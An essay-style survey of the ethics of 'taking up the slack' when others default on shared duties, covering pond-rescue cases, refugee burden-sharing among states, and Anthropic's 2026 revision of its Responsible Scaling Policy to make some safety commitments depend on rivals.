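Kugelberg and Stemplowska complicate this by noting that burdens on rescuers are part of the outcome, and that one person who makes ten rescues may bear a greater burden than ten people who make one each. Suppose a swimmer's first rescue takes one unit of effort, her second two, and so on up to ten as she tires. Ten adults making one rescue each would use ten units in total, while one adult making all ten would use fifty-five. The children's lives matter far more than that effort, so she must still save them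 all.

With less at stake she might have to stop sooner. If the wind has blown ten hats into the pond, and getting a hat back is worth six and a half units to its owner, ten people should fetch one each. A person acting alone should fetch six, because she would lose seven units by fetching the seventh and its owner would gain only six and a half. When the others default, her duty rises from one hat to six, and four hats stay in the water. The same would happen if a fallen tree kept the others away.

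Unlike trees, people respond to what others do, and a consequentialist must take this into account. If the tenth adult's refusal to take up the slack would bring the nine back in time, or make them more likely to help next time, refusing might have the better outcome. Cohen, whom Finley quotes, feared that a person who knows that those with "tenderer consciences" will make up for his failure has less reason to resist the temptation to give nothing.

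Singer answered a version of this worry in 1972, the claim that private giving lets governments escape their responsibilities. He thought a government was at least as likely to take an absence of private gifts as a sign that its citizens did not care. He also put the burden of proof on people who refuse to give, since their refusal certainly leaves some suffering unrelieved and they can seldom point to any good it does. For a consequentialist, though, whether refusing gets defaulters to do their share is an empirical question. If it did, that would be one more fact to weigh, but the defaulters' guilt would still not matter in itself.

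Non-consequentialists can also hold this view. Deontologists, who deny that the rightness of an act depends only on its outcome, usually think that a person may decline to bring about the best outcome when doing so would be a heavy burden. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that this permission depends on the size of the burden. The adult must carry out the ten rescues as long as the burden is reasonable, and may stop once it isn't. Where a reasonable burden ends is a hard question, but neither the tree nor the departing adults change the answer. Stemplowska defends such a duty in cases of dire need, where she thinks an unreasonable burden is the only excuse for not helping. She argues that unfairness between helpers cannot make an otherwise acceptable burden unreasonable.

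### The same need

The strongest reason for the view is that a child in the water needs help just as badly whether the other adults left or a tree kept them away. Garrett Cullity, whom Stemplowska quotes, thinks the reasons to rescue someone a defaulter has left behind are the ordinary ones: "he desperately needs it, and I could easily help."

Other cases support this. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe ten people with rabies, five of whom caught it by chance and five of whom were deliberately infected by someone using a sick dog. Only the second group has been wronged, yet all ten should have an equal chance of prompt treatment. Stemplowska adds that nobody decent would refuse to help orphaned children because a murderer rather than a disease had killed their parents. Helpers routinely owe more because other people have acted wrongly, and she asks why it should be different when the wrong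 is a failure to rescue.

Murphy can accept both examples. His cap counts the need left by past wrongs and excludes only what other helpers fail to do from now on. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that any such starting point is arbitrary. If one adult reaches the pond at 10.05 and another arrives twenty seconds later, there is no reason to divide the children between them at one moment rather than another.

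The departure of the other nine adults raises the same difficulty. If they are still within earshot, they could all comply from now on, so the tenth adult's part is to rescue one child. If they have driven too far to get back in time, only she can now comply at this pond, so on a literal reading of Murphy's test her part is to rescue all ten. It is hard to believe that what she owes the children depends on how far the others have driven.

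Miller objects that defaulters, unlike trees, are agents who remain responsible for what they failed to do. This objection does not rely on a starting time. Kugelberg and Stemplowska answer that people do not ordinarily think a wrongdoer's responsibility is a reason to withhold help from the victim. This answer refutes the claim that the tenth adult may go home, but Miller does not make that claim. The child's need alone does not settle whether the child has a right to that adult's help.

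### What the view leaves out

The tenth adult has a complaint against the nine who walked away, but she could not have one against a tree. Finley argues that defaulters wrong both the people they fail to rescue and the people who take up their slack.

Singer's principles cover what a helper owes to people in need, but not what helpers owe one another. He allows the rescuers at the picnic to be furious, but that does not show that they were wronged, since people can be just as furious about a wrong done to somebody else. The omission does not show that he is mistaken about the rescue, because an adult may owe the children all ten rescues and still have been treated badly by the adults who did not help.

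Whether the others chose to leave does matter afterwards. Suppose she ruins an expensive coat on her seventh trip into the water. She has good grounds to ask the others to pay for it, since they chose to leave, but she could hardly demand this if a tree had blocked them. A theory that treats the two cases alike in every respect cannot explain the difference.

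## Karnein, Owen and Finley: slack-taking is unfair and still required

Singer says what the tenth adult owes the children in the pond, but not what the nine who walked away owe her. In 2014 the philosopher Anja Karnein argued that what an agent owes to people in need is a separate question from how that agent stands towards the others who share the duty.

Karnein accepts Murphy's claim that slack-taking is unfair and Miller's claim that the defaulters remain responsible for the abandoned children, but she denies that either point releases the tenth adult. She argues that the duty to take up the slack still holds in a number of circumstances.

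Suppose a nurse finds that her colleague has skipped the night shift, leaving her with twenty patients instead of ten. She has a serious complaint against the colleague, and she may demand an apology, a swap of shifts or extra pay. But if she withheld medicine from ten of the patients, she would punish the wrong people. The case shows that a complaint against a fellow duty-bearer does not automatically justify refusing the person who needs help. It does not prove that a stranger at a pond has a duty to help, because the nurse's job obliges her to treat her patients and the stranger has no such job.

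Karnein and Singer can therefore agree about the rescue but disagree about the nine who left. Karnein thinks the nine did more than leave the tenth with extra work. They treated the tenth unfairly, which a fallen tree could not have done. She also disagrees with defenders of slack-taking who weigh the unfairness against the victims' interests, an approach Bajaj (2019) develops in *The weight of fairness*. On that approach, unfairness counts against the duty but is outweighed when lives are at stake, whereas Karnein thinks it does not count against the duty at all.

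Miller could accept Karnein's distinction and still hold that the remaining victims have no right to the rescuer's help. Murphy could reply that the two matters are not separate for beneficence, which he sees as a joint project. The distinction removes two reasons for thinking that the duty stops at the fair share, but a defender of slack-taking still has to say where the duty comes from and whether anyone may enforce it.

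### Stemplowska's answers to five objections

Stemplowska (2016) defends the duty to take up the slack in cases of dire need against objections based on the structure of the duty to aid, fair shares, responsibility, intuition and perverse consequences.

Stemplowska keeps Murphy's idea that the duty to aid belongs to the group but changes the rule for deriving each member's duty from it. Her rule puts effectiveness strictly before fairness, so members must meet the need and, among the ways of meeting it, choose the fairest. Suppose six children are drowning and only two of three equally able adults will help. The two could save all six by making three rescues each or by splitting them four and two, and her rule requires three each because that is fairer. Two rescues each would match the original shares, but two children would drown, so her rule excludes that division without considering its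 fairness.

She adds that other people's wrongdoing already affects what the duty not to harm requires. A person may normally give a thirsty man a glass of water, but not after seeing someone else poison it. She sees no reason why others' wrongdoing should not affect duties to help as well.

She denies that unfairness can make a reasonable burden unreasonable. She also points out that burdens need not rise steadily as a person does more. Someone might lose a friendship by doing her fair share, then lose nothing comparable by taking up the slack. Murphy can accept this second point, since his cap applies only to sacrifice.

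The objection about responsibility is that taking up the slack treats defaulters as forces of nature. Stemplowska replies that a "responsible" person can mean someone who behaves well, or someone who is able to do her duty and must answer for it if she does not. We can expect a person to default, and so doubt that she is responsible in the first sense, while still holding her fully answerable, just as a bank that sets money aside for bad loans still requires every borrower to repay.

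Stemplowska restricts the duty to cases of dire need, which makes it less counterintuitive. She doubts that lecturers must mark exams a colleague has neglected, or that parents must finish tidying up after a school event when other parents have slipped away, although in both cases a group owes the result to someone. If she is right, people who share a duty do not always have to take up the slack, and the children's need must explain why they do at the pond.

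The remaining objection is about perverse consequences. Cohen worries that the duty tempts people to default. Finley's partial answer is that defaulters remain responsible for their share even when somebody else does it, so nobody can escape wrongdoing by relying on a more conscientious neighbour. But he concedes that he has nothing to say about Cohen's point as a psychological claim.

Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, treats slack-taking as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Suppose two coastal states must send a total of two rescue boats. Each state values saving all the lives at 4 and pays 1 for each boat it sends. If each sends one boat, each ends up with 3. If one sends nothing and the other sends both, the defaulter ends up with 4 and the complier with 2. If neither sends any, both get nothing. When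 the other state is determined to default, a complier does better to send both boats than one, because one boat saves only half the lives and leaves it with 1. So each state gains by being the first to make clear it will send nothing, and a well-known duty to take up the slack makes this tactic safer.

A right to repayment would remove the defaulter's gain, because if it had to pay for the second boat afterwards, both states would end up with 3. For default to leave it worse off, it would have to pay something extra. The perverse incentive therefore comes from combining a duty to take up the slack with letting the defaulter keep its gain, and threatening to let people drown is not the only way to remove it.

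### Five states and one refugee crisis

Helpers in a pond rescue meet once, but refugees keep arriving for years, and states can push them onto each other. The principle of non-refoulement, the basic legal protection for refugees, forbids states to send them back to a place where their lives or freedom would be in danger. In *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, Owen (2018) answers criticisms from the philosopher Matthias Hoesch. He adapts an imaginary case from Hoesch to compare his own view with Hoesch's and Miller's.

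State R has collapsed. Five working states, A to E, have equal capacities and need to provide thirty units of refugee protection between them, so each state's fair share is six. State A is R's only neighbour and provides twelve. B, C and D provide four each and refuse to provide more. E provides six. A and E know they cannot effectively force B, C or D to do more.

| State | Fair share | Actual burden | Burden on Owen's view |
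|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| B, C and D, each | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| All five | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Miller, Hoesch and Owen all think that B, C and D are acting unjustly. They disagree about E, which has done its fair share while A carries twice as much.

On Miller's view, E has at most a humanitarian duty to take more refugees, so nobody may force it to do so. Unprotected refugees may have a secondary complaint against E if it refuses help it could reasonably give, but their main complaint is against B, C and D.

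Hoesch takes a middle position. Even a state that has done its fair share must accept refugees who are on its territory or at its border if it cannot transfer them safely to a state that has done less. So A must protect the people who have crossed from R. E may refuse to take any of them from A, and may use border controls to keep others from arriving, as long as those controls do not force other states to carry more than E does. Hoesch also thinks A may sometimes pressure E in self-defence, because A's burden is unfairly heavy. E may resist, since it has no duty to take more. On Owen's reconstruction, neither state wrongs the other, whichever succeeds. The outcome would then depend on which is stronger.

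Owen holds that E has a duty of justice to take three units from A. The five states share a duty to protect all the refugees. B, C and D provide twelve units between them and will not provide more, so eighteen remain for A and E, the two states that respect the duty. Fairness requires A and E to divide these in proportion to their capacities, which are equal, so each takes nine. If E had twice A's capacity, A would take six and E twelve. Neither state has to take more than it can reasonably bear.

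Hoesch objects that a transfer would only exchange one inequality for another. E and A would become more equal, but E would move further away from B, C and D. Compared with the ideal of six each, he sees no difference between 12, 6, 4, 4, 4 and 9, 9, 4, 4, 4. He is right on one way of counting, which adds up how far each party is from its fair share. Before the transfer, A is six units away and the three defaulters are two away each. After it, A and E are three away each and the defaulters are still two away, so the total is twelve in both cases.

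Owen replies that this leaves out a third change, since A also moves closer to B, C and D. The gaps between every pair of states add up to 36 before the transfer and 30 after it. He also points out that each extra unit is usually a heavier burden than the last. A health service that copes easily with six units may be under strain at nine, and every unit after that needs additional resources. Suppose the first unit places a burden of 1 on a state, the second 2, and so on. Before the transfer, A's burden would be 78 and E's 21, or 99 together. Afterwards each would bear 45, or 90 together. The transfer adds 24 to E's burden and takes 33 off A's, and no refugee goes without protection in either case.

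This makes E's duty in the example look less like the tenth adult's duty at the pond. A is already protecting the refugees whom the others turned away, so E takes up the slack partly for A's sake. The refugees' need alone would not oblige E to do so unless A's protection was likely to fail under the strain. Owen needs the further claim that those who share a duty must spread its burdens as fairly as they can, even after some have defaulted. Hoesch agrees that protection comes first but does not think that justice requires spreading the burdens in this way.

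### Who should bear the cost of default

Owen thinks the strongest argument against stopping at fair shares is that doing so illegitimately shifts a burden from the group that owes the duty to the people it is owed to. A group that shares a duty to remedy an injustice must remedy it effectively, divide the work, and see that its members do their parts. When some members default and the rest say that justice requires only their fair shares, the burden falls on the victims, who had no part in dividing the work.

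Murphy thinks compliers should not have to suffer for other people's moral failings. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) replies on behalf of those who need aid: "Surely they should not have to suffer because of others' moral failings, either." Their loss is also much greater. When others default, either a complier or a victim must bear the loss, and both are innocent. Fairness between the complier and the defaulter does not show that the victim should bear it.

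Miller would say that the victim can still claim the missing help from the defaulters, as Mary can claim half of the repair bill from Ben. This works fairly well for debts, which people can pay late. Ben's half will be just as useful to Mary next month, but a refugee whom a state turns away at sea may not live to press the claim.

A harder question is why the compliers should be answerable for the group's failure. Owen answers with the example of a neighbourhood where children regularly swim and sometimes get into difficulty. All the adults must train as lifeguards and serve on a rota, and the community has the authority to punish those who don't do their part but chooses not to. One day thirty children are drowning and five equally able adults are on duty. Bert, Charlie and Doug save four each and go home. Owen argues that Alf and Ed must then save nine each, provided that this does not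 unreasonably risk their own lives. They are answerable for the result because they belong to a community whose collective choices allowed the other three to leave.

The neighbourhood example is close to the refugee case in its numbers, but the neighbourhood could have enforced its rota, whereas A and E cannot make B, C and D do anything. Perhaps the five states together could have set up penalties years ago. But if E argued for penalties and the others voted them down, it is not clear why E should be liable for their choice. Owen accepts that if states do not form a community capable of collective choice, this would count against his claim that others may force a state to do more than its fair share. He does not think it affects E's duty to relieve A.

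Stemplowska thinks dire need is enough to ground a duty to do more than one's fair share, without appeal to a community. A community that can organise enforcement has more power to relieve the need, but the need is still the reason to act. She adds that if need alone were not enough, the duty would be owed to the other members of the community and not to the victims. Her account fits the case of an outvoted complier better, since a refugee at sea needs E's help just as much whether or not E voted for a system of penalties.

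Owen also questions Miller's starting point for fair shares. A state that protects its own people's rights and violates nobody else's has arguably already done its share. Refugees exist largely because other states have not done theirs. If a state never has a duty of justice to make up for others' defaults, it is hard to see why it owes refugees even the fair share of protection that Miller says it does. Miller could answer that the arrival of refugees creates a new task with new shares, but he would then have to explain why another new task does not arise when B, C and D refuse to do their shares.

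### Objections to the middle view

Hoesch thinks pond rescues are a poor model for refugee protection. People constantly move between countries, border controls never work perfectly, and no state declares once and for all that it will accept no more refugees. So there is no fixed group of willing states to divide the remainder, and Hoesch concludes that it makes no sense to say such a group should divide it fairly. Owen accepts these facts but rejects the conclusion. His five states are a simplification, and he thinks a duty can be hard to apply and still be a duty.

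Owen has two complaints of his own about Hoesch's view. One is that it favours states far from the crisis. A distant state can stop refugees from arriving once it has done its fair share, but a neighbour cannot, so the neighbour is left with the refugees other states refuse. This might be tolerable if geography were just luck, but Owen argues that past and present global injustices have done much to determine which states produce refugees or border those that do, so Hoesch's rule adds to a disadvantage that is already unjust.

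The other complaint is that Hoesch's view gives A a strong incentive to help refugees get past E's border controls, because those who reach E's territory acquire a claim that those in A do not have. Since Hoesch also allows A to resist its unfair burden, his view seems to permit a state to assist people-smuggling. A would have less need to do this if E were required to accept a transfer of refugees.

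Stemplowska tests a harsher reading of Hoesch's view, on which E may close its borders even to people who have not reached safety anywhere. In her example, ten people are drowning in a lake with ten zones, each assigned to one rescuer, who must save anybody who reaches his zone. On the harsh reading, a rescuer who has saved one person may fence off his zone as long as the others have not fenced off theirs, even if he knows that none of them will save anyone. She finds this plainly unacceptable, though she allows that Hoesch might reject it too. On a more charitable reading, E may turn away only people who are already safe in another country. Hoesch then disagrees with Stemplowska less, and mainly disputes E's duty to relieve A.

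### Burden dumping

Cohen, Murphy and Miller think some principles treat compliers unfairly by asking them to do more. Finley thinks the unfairness comes instead from the people who default, whom he calls burden dumpers because they unload onto others a burden they should have borne.

Finley separates two complaints. Suppose two swimmers could easily save one drowning child each, but one does nothing and the other, with difficulty, saves both. A child has what he calls a deontic complaint against the idle swimmer, who ignored a duty to her. The other swimmer has a fairness complaint, even though nobody drowned, because the idle swimmer's culpable failure made her do more than her share.

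On his account, four things determine how many rescues a person must make: her abilities, the size of the need, the total burden she can reasonably be asked to bear, and the part of the need that others can be expected to meet. Finley uses "expected" in two senses. Others can be expected to do their fair share in the sense that they ought to, which determines what each of them is responsible for. They may also be expected to do nothing, in the sense that anyone can predict it, which increases the need that the compliers face. The complier must therefore do more, but the others are just as responsible for the part they left undone.

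On Finley's account, then, each additional person who could help and does not is another person the victim can blame, and this does not reduce anyone else's guilt. In Finley's case of three drowning children and two unequal swimmers, suppose the stronger swimmer, who ought to save two, saves none. If the weaker swimmer exhausts herself and saves two, only the stronger swimmer wrongs the child who drowns. If she saves one when she could have saved two, both swimmers wrong both of the children left in the water. Miller would deny that the weaker swimmer has wronged them.

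#### Six children and three rescuers

The idea of dumping a burden becomes harder to apply when several people default. In Finley's case, six children are drowning and three equally good swimmers are present: Jones, Smith and the narrator. Each can save two children easily and three at most. A fair division is two each. The narrator saves two, sees that the others intend to do nothing, and goes back for a third. By then it is too late to save the other three children.

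The narrator seems to have a complaint against both Jones and Smith for the third rescue. But Jones can reply that Smith was never going to help, so even if she had joined in, she and the narrator would have had to save three each. The narrator saved three anyway, so Jones made no difference to his burden. Smith can make the same argument. If both excuses work, the narrator has done more than his fair share, yet nobody has treated him unfairly.

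The puzzle depends on the narrator being able to save only three children. Had he been able to save all six, Jones's help would have cut his rescues from six to three, and her excuse would have failed. Once he is at his limit, further default adds nothing to his burden, because any additional harm falls on the children. Jones's excuse therefore concerns only the narrator and does not make her failure to save the children any less bad.

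Finley answers the excuse with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but each vote for the winner pushes towards the victory and helps to cause it. Similarly, Jones's inaction and Smith's both push towards the narrator's extra burden. If Jones had helped, her action would have pushed the other way, even though the narrator would still have had to make three rescues.

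A push is not enough for blame, however. A voter whose hand jerks may add a vote for a terrible candidate without being at fault. Finley therefore adds a condition from David Brink and Dana Nelkin that people deserve blame only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. They must have been able to recognise what was right and act on it, and their circumstances must not have prevented them from doing so.

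Jones could use this condition to argue that she had no opportunity to lighten the narrator's load. A poisoning case shows what is wrong with her reply. The narrator needs an antidote made of two ingredients, each useless without the other. Jones has one and Smith has the other. If Jones rushes to help and Smith refuses, the narrator dies and only Smith is to blame. If both refuse, both are to blame, although neither could have saved him alone. Each person's blame depends on whether she was willing to do her part. In the pond case, Jones could have done her part by saving two children, but she did not.

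Finley draws a general test from these cases. A person helps to dump a burden if she had a fair opportunity to do her part, she failed to respond to the reasons for doing it, and her failure, together with any similar failures by others, is enough to leave the compliers with more than their fair share of the costs. Jones and Smith both meet this test.

Finley rejects a rival solution, which he attributes to Michael Ridge, that would spread the slack between the rescuers and the people in need so that every extra helper lightens everyone's load a little. He objects that it treats people who are owed help as though they owed part of it themselves. Owen makes a similar objection to leaving refugees with the burden of default.

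### What the helper can claim

Finley agrees with Karnein that the unfairness does not weigh against the duty to take up the slack. He thinks it should count against the defaulters instead, for instance when deciding what compensation they owe to those who did their share for them. A helper who went back for a third child can therefore ask the others to compensate her for the extra work.

He gives no formula for the amount, and the six-children case shows that one would be hard to find. If Jones alone defaults, Smith and the narrator save three children each, so Jones owes them compensation for two extra rescues. If Smith defaults as well, the narrator makes one extra rescue and can claim only for that, so Jones and Smith might owe him half each. Jones's bill would then fall from two rescues to half a rescue because Smith behaved as badly as she did, even though three children drowned. Payments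 can compensate helpers, but they are a poor measure of how badly the defaulters behaved.

The claim also becomes less specific when people may choose whom to help, because a helper can then demand that a defaulter contribute somewhere, but not that it contribute to the helper's own effort. Finley imagines that Italy rescues migrants at sea, Bulgaria rescues those crossing its land border, and France does nothing. After Italy complains, France begins to help Bulgaria. Finley accepts that Italy then has no complaint against France, even though Italy's burden has not changed, because France may choose which rescue effort to support and now does its fair share. Before that, Italy had a complaint against every agent in the world that was doing less than its share of rescue work, provided that full compliance would have reduced Italy's burden.

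Sometimes a defaulter tries to make a complier do the extra work. Stemplowska thinks the complier can then claim compensation both for having to take up the slack and for the coercion, since the defaulter could have done the work itself. She does not think the complier may resist, because resisting would leave the refugees without protection. She compares this to a car theft that the owner could stop only by killing the thief. The thief violates the owner's rights even though the owner must let him drive away.

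Owen, in earlier work, proposed that a state which falls short of its fair share should face heavier penalties than one which does its share but refuses to take up the slack. Stemplowska doubts that this always holds. If ten states each left ten thousand people in danger and one complier could help all hundred thousand, she thinks it plausible that the complier should face the stronger measures, because its task is now more urgent. She is prepared to go this far in separating what compliers owe the victims from how others have treated the compliers. A complier might reasonably object that this goes too far, because those threatening it most severely would include the ones who caused the problem.

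Complaints can also be useful before anyone pays compensation. Finley observes that the people who take up the slack are sometimes better placed than the victims to hold defaulters to account. His example is climate policy in the United States. People in other countries often suffer most from the US government's failures, but American citizens can do most to change its policy. They can complain about the harm to others and about the extra work that the government's inaction has left them.

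### A reply on behalf of Murphy

*The limits of nonideal duties* (2024), published after Finley's article, partly defends Murphy's rejection of a duty to take up the slack. It argues that three common objections to his account fail, and that fair shares, as it interprets them, may require at least as much help for people in need as slack-taking does. The second claim is less surprising given that a rich person who has given little so far may be far below Murphy's cap.

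The article also charges defenders of slack-taking with saying too little about where the duty ends, and the charge has some merit. Finley leaves the amount open and Owen says only that the burden must not be unreasonable, while Murphy sets a definite cap in principle. If his cap is high, the tenth adult may have to make the same rescues on either view. Murphy lets her stop at the cap, while Owen and Stemplowska let her stop only when the next rescue would burden her more than anyone could reasonably ask.

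## AI labs that promise less if their rivals do less

The question so far has been whether someone must do more than her fair share when others don't do theirs. Some people think she may then do less. That view fails in Singer's pond case, because a bystander must still rescue a drowning child when others refuse to help. But Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, adopted a version of it in February 2026, when it dropped a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards and made new promises that depend partly on what its competitors do.

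### Assurance and futility

One argument for doing less concerns assurance, the confidence that others will do their part. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would fall prey to others and ruin himself. He thought that the laws of nature, his basic rules for living in peace, always oblige people to want everyone to follow them, but oblige people to act on them only when it is safe.

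Hobbes's argument gives a careful lab less of an excuse than it may seem to. He also held that someone who breaks the rules when he can rely on others to keep them is seeking war, so anyone who uses the excuse must be ready to comply once others do. The excuse also rests on self-preservation. A man may be killed if his neighbours break the rules, but when a company loses customers to a careless rival, its investors lose money and its staff may have to find other jobs. If the company has a strong excuse, it must come from what its decline would do to everyone else.

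The other argument is that restraint by one agent may achieve nothing. Valentini imagines a boulder that rolls across the mouth of a cave and traps a couple inside. Some tourists nearby could easily move it together, but one person pushing alone would be useless and might do harm. None is willing to help, and they all know this. The couple have brain damage from lack of oxygen by the time a rescue team frees them. Valentini concludes that no tourist violated a duty to push, because each had to push only if the others would. She thinks the tourists are bad people, but that none of them is responsible for the injuries.

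That is hard to reconcile with Finley's poisoning case, where he blames both holders of the antidote because neither was willing to do her part. By the same reasoning, a tourist has a good excuse for not pushing if they would have pushed had the others joined in, but not otherwise.

Valentini's main concern is the natural duty of justice, Rawls's name for the duty to support just institutions and help create them where they are missing. John, a British shopkeeper, thinks his country treats its poor unjustly. Doing his fair share to reform it would mean funding campaigns and putting off refurbishing his shop. Reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and he can be almost certain that too few will join him. Valentini thinks it would be wasteful and unfair to insist that he do his share anyway.

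She limits this permission. John must be able to foresee with a high degree of certainty that acting would be pointless, so mere doubt about whether others will help does not release him. He should also show that he is willing to do his part, unless showing this is plainly pointless, because people may otherwise wrongly conclude from each other's silence that nobody would cooperate. And someone who helped cause an injustice may have to campaign against it to express regret, even if the campaign will fail.

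John also keeps the money he would have spent on reform, so he can do more to help people in other ways. Giving more than two hundred pounds to Oxfam might have been a considerable sacrifice on top of his political spending. Now he can easily afford it, and Valentini says he ought to give it as a matter of beneficence. If the same holds for a lab, it ought to use some of what it saves when restraint would be pointless to help people in other ways.

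### What Anthropic changed

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The second version, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, explains the reasoning more fully. Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers.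 If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

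Anthropic's promises about its own models and its recommendations for all leading developers differ most for the more dangerous models. If one of its models could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3, which include automated filters on dangerous requests and controls on who can bypass them. It recommends that every leading developer of such a model be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to SL4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND, and it does not promise to reach that standard alone.

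An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. Two of the three promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to AI research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
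| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table does not cover a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table leaves out, and it adds in its published notes on changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That freedom does not commit it to pausing, though companies do sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did when it paused some training in August 2026.

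The second row fits Hobbes's reasoning, since a company that can rely on others to take precautions has no excuse for failing to take them itself. In the first row, restraint does a company little harm because no rival is close enough to take advantage of it. But if Anthropic is six months ahead and delays a model by five months, it may no longer have a significant lead, in which case the promise lapses even if the model is still unsafe.

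The word "all" in the second row also matters. Suppose three of Anthropic's four close competitors can show that they have contained the risk, but the fourth cannot. Anthropic's promise to delay until it matches the others then does not apply, as if one adult leaving the pond released the rest from a promise to stay. Anthropic would still have to try to copy better safeguards it could afford, but it would not have to hold back a model while it did so.

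Some obligations apply whatever competitors do. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies on that comparison to justify going ahead in a high-risk industry, it must compare its rivals' safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in Anthropic's governance, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

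These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse without anyone noticing, but they do not settle whether the excuse is good. The company can also change the rules, and the policy went through nine versions in its first three years. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its similar document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company still used the framework in September to judge whether its Astra model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

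### When restraint does good alone

The fair-share view does not let an agent do less just because others do less. In Miller's example of the borrowed car, Charles still owes his half of the repair bill when Ben refuses to pay. To justify doing less, a careful lab therefore needs to show that its own share would do no good, or would do harm, unless others did theirs.

Suppose four labs each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, for a total of 8, ignoring any overlap. If one lab improves its safeguards enough to cut its part to half a point and the others change nothing, the total falls to 6.5. If it stops work altogether and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 6.

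Stopping makes things worse only if it makes the other labs more dangerous. They might hire the staff who leave, for example, or lose the benefit of the careful lab's safety research. To outweigh the gain, the three would together have to add more than 2 points, or over two thirds of a point each on average. That could happen, but Anthropic's policy says only that a pause by one developer "could" leave the world less safe. A lab that relies on this argument should explain why it expects the other labs to add more risk than its stopping would remove.

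The argument also applies to some precautions much better than others. If a rival offers an equally capable model without filters, someone seeking help with a biological weapon can use that model instead, so a company's own filters may prevent very little. Research into whether its own models will sabotage their developers does not lose its value in this way, because a rival's untrustworthy model does not make the company's model more trustworthy.

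Anthropic promises to keep its filters against weapons whatever its rivals do. If the futility of acting alone were the only consideration, it should have made those filters conditional first. Keeping them regardless seems right, because they fall under the duty not to harm, and supplying a poisoner is wrong even when another shop would serve him. For the same reason, the claim that a company's model adds little to the total risk is a weak defence. Anthropic's claim that stopping would increase the total risk is stronger, but people who think the duty not to harm is strict will reject that too, just as they would not let a dealer in dangerous drugs stay in business because worse dealers might replace him.

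Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations are a useful guide to its fair share because they set out what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that anything less from Anthropic would therefore be insufficient by definition. He finds it unclear how hard Anthropic will try to meet the recommendations if others do not. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic failed to meet them while in the lead, this would show that voluntary self-governance had largely failed.

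Anthropic's position has some support here. If every lab delayed its next model by six months, each might lose a billion dollars in sales. If one lab delayed alone, its customers might leave and it might lose four billion. Murphy's principle limits what an agent must sacrifice, so it need not require the lab to lose the extra three billion, to the extent that the delay is a matter of beneficence. It would normally still require the lab to spend the first billion wherever it would do the most good. Similarly, Valentini says that John must give more to people in need once he stops paying for hopeless reforms. Neither argument lets the lab drop the delay and keep all the savings.

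### What people expected from the old pledge

A company that has promised something may owe more than its fair share. Valentini thinks people acquire duties of justice to take up the slack when they sign a contract or accept a role that includes doing so. She compares two universities. At one, everybody understands that lecturers cover for absent colleagues, so students can complain about a lecturer who refuses. At the other, there is no such understanding, so students can complain only about the colleagues who failed to do their part.

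Anthropic's critics think it is in a position like that of the first group of lecturers. In thezvi's account, people relied on the earlier policy when making important decisions, and abandoning it made future cooperation harder, between labs and with governments. He gives the company credit for announcing the change openly and in advance. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the original policy read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said directly that the policy depended on others making similar commitments.

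Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a living document. That would answer a complaint about changes to its tests or security rules, but it is a weaker answer to people who joined or supported the company because they believed it would stop if it could not make a model safe. Voluntary promises usually leave room for revision, but people can fairly expect a company not to remove the part that mattered most to them. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake. If he is right, the company had good reason to change them, but it may still owe something to those who relied on them.

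One advantage of a conditional promise is that it gives a rival that wants Anthropic to slow down a reason to become safer itself. The old, unconditional pledge gave rivals no such reason, so it was open to Cohen's worry about tempting others to default.

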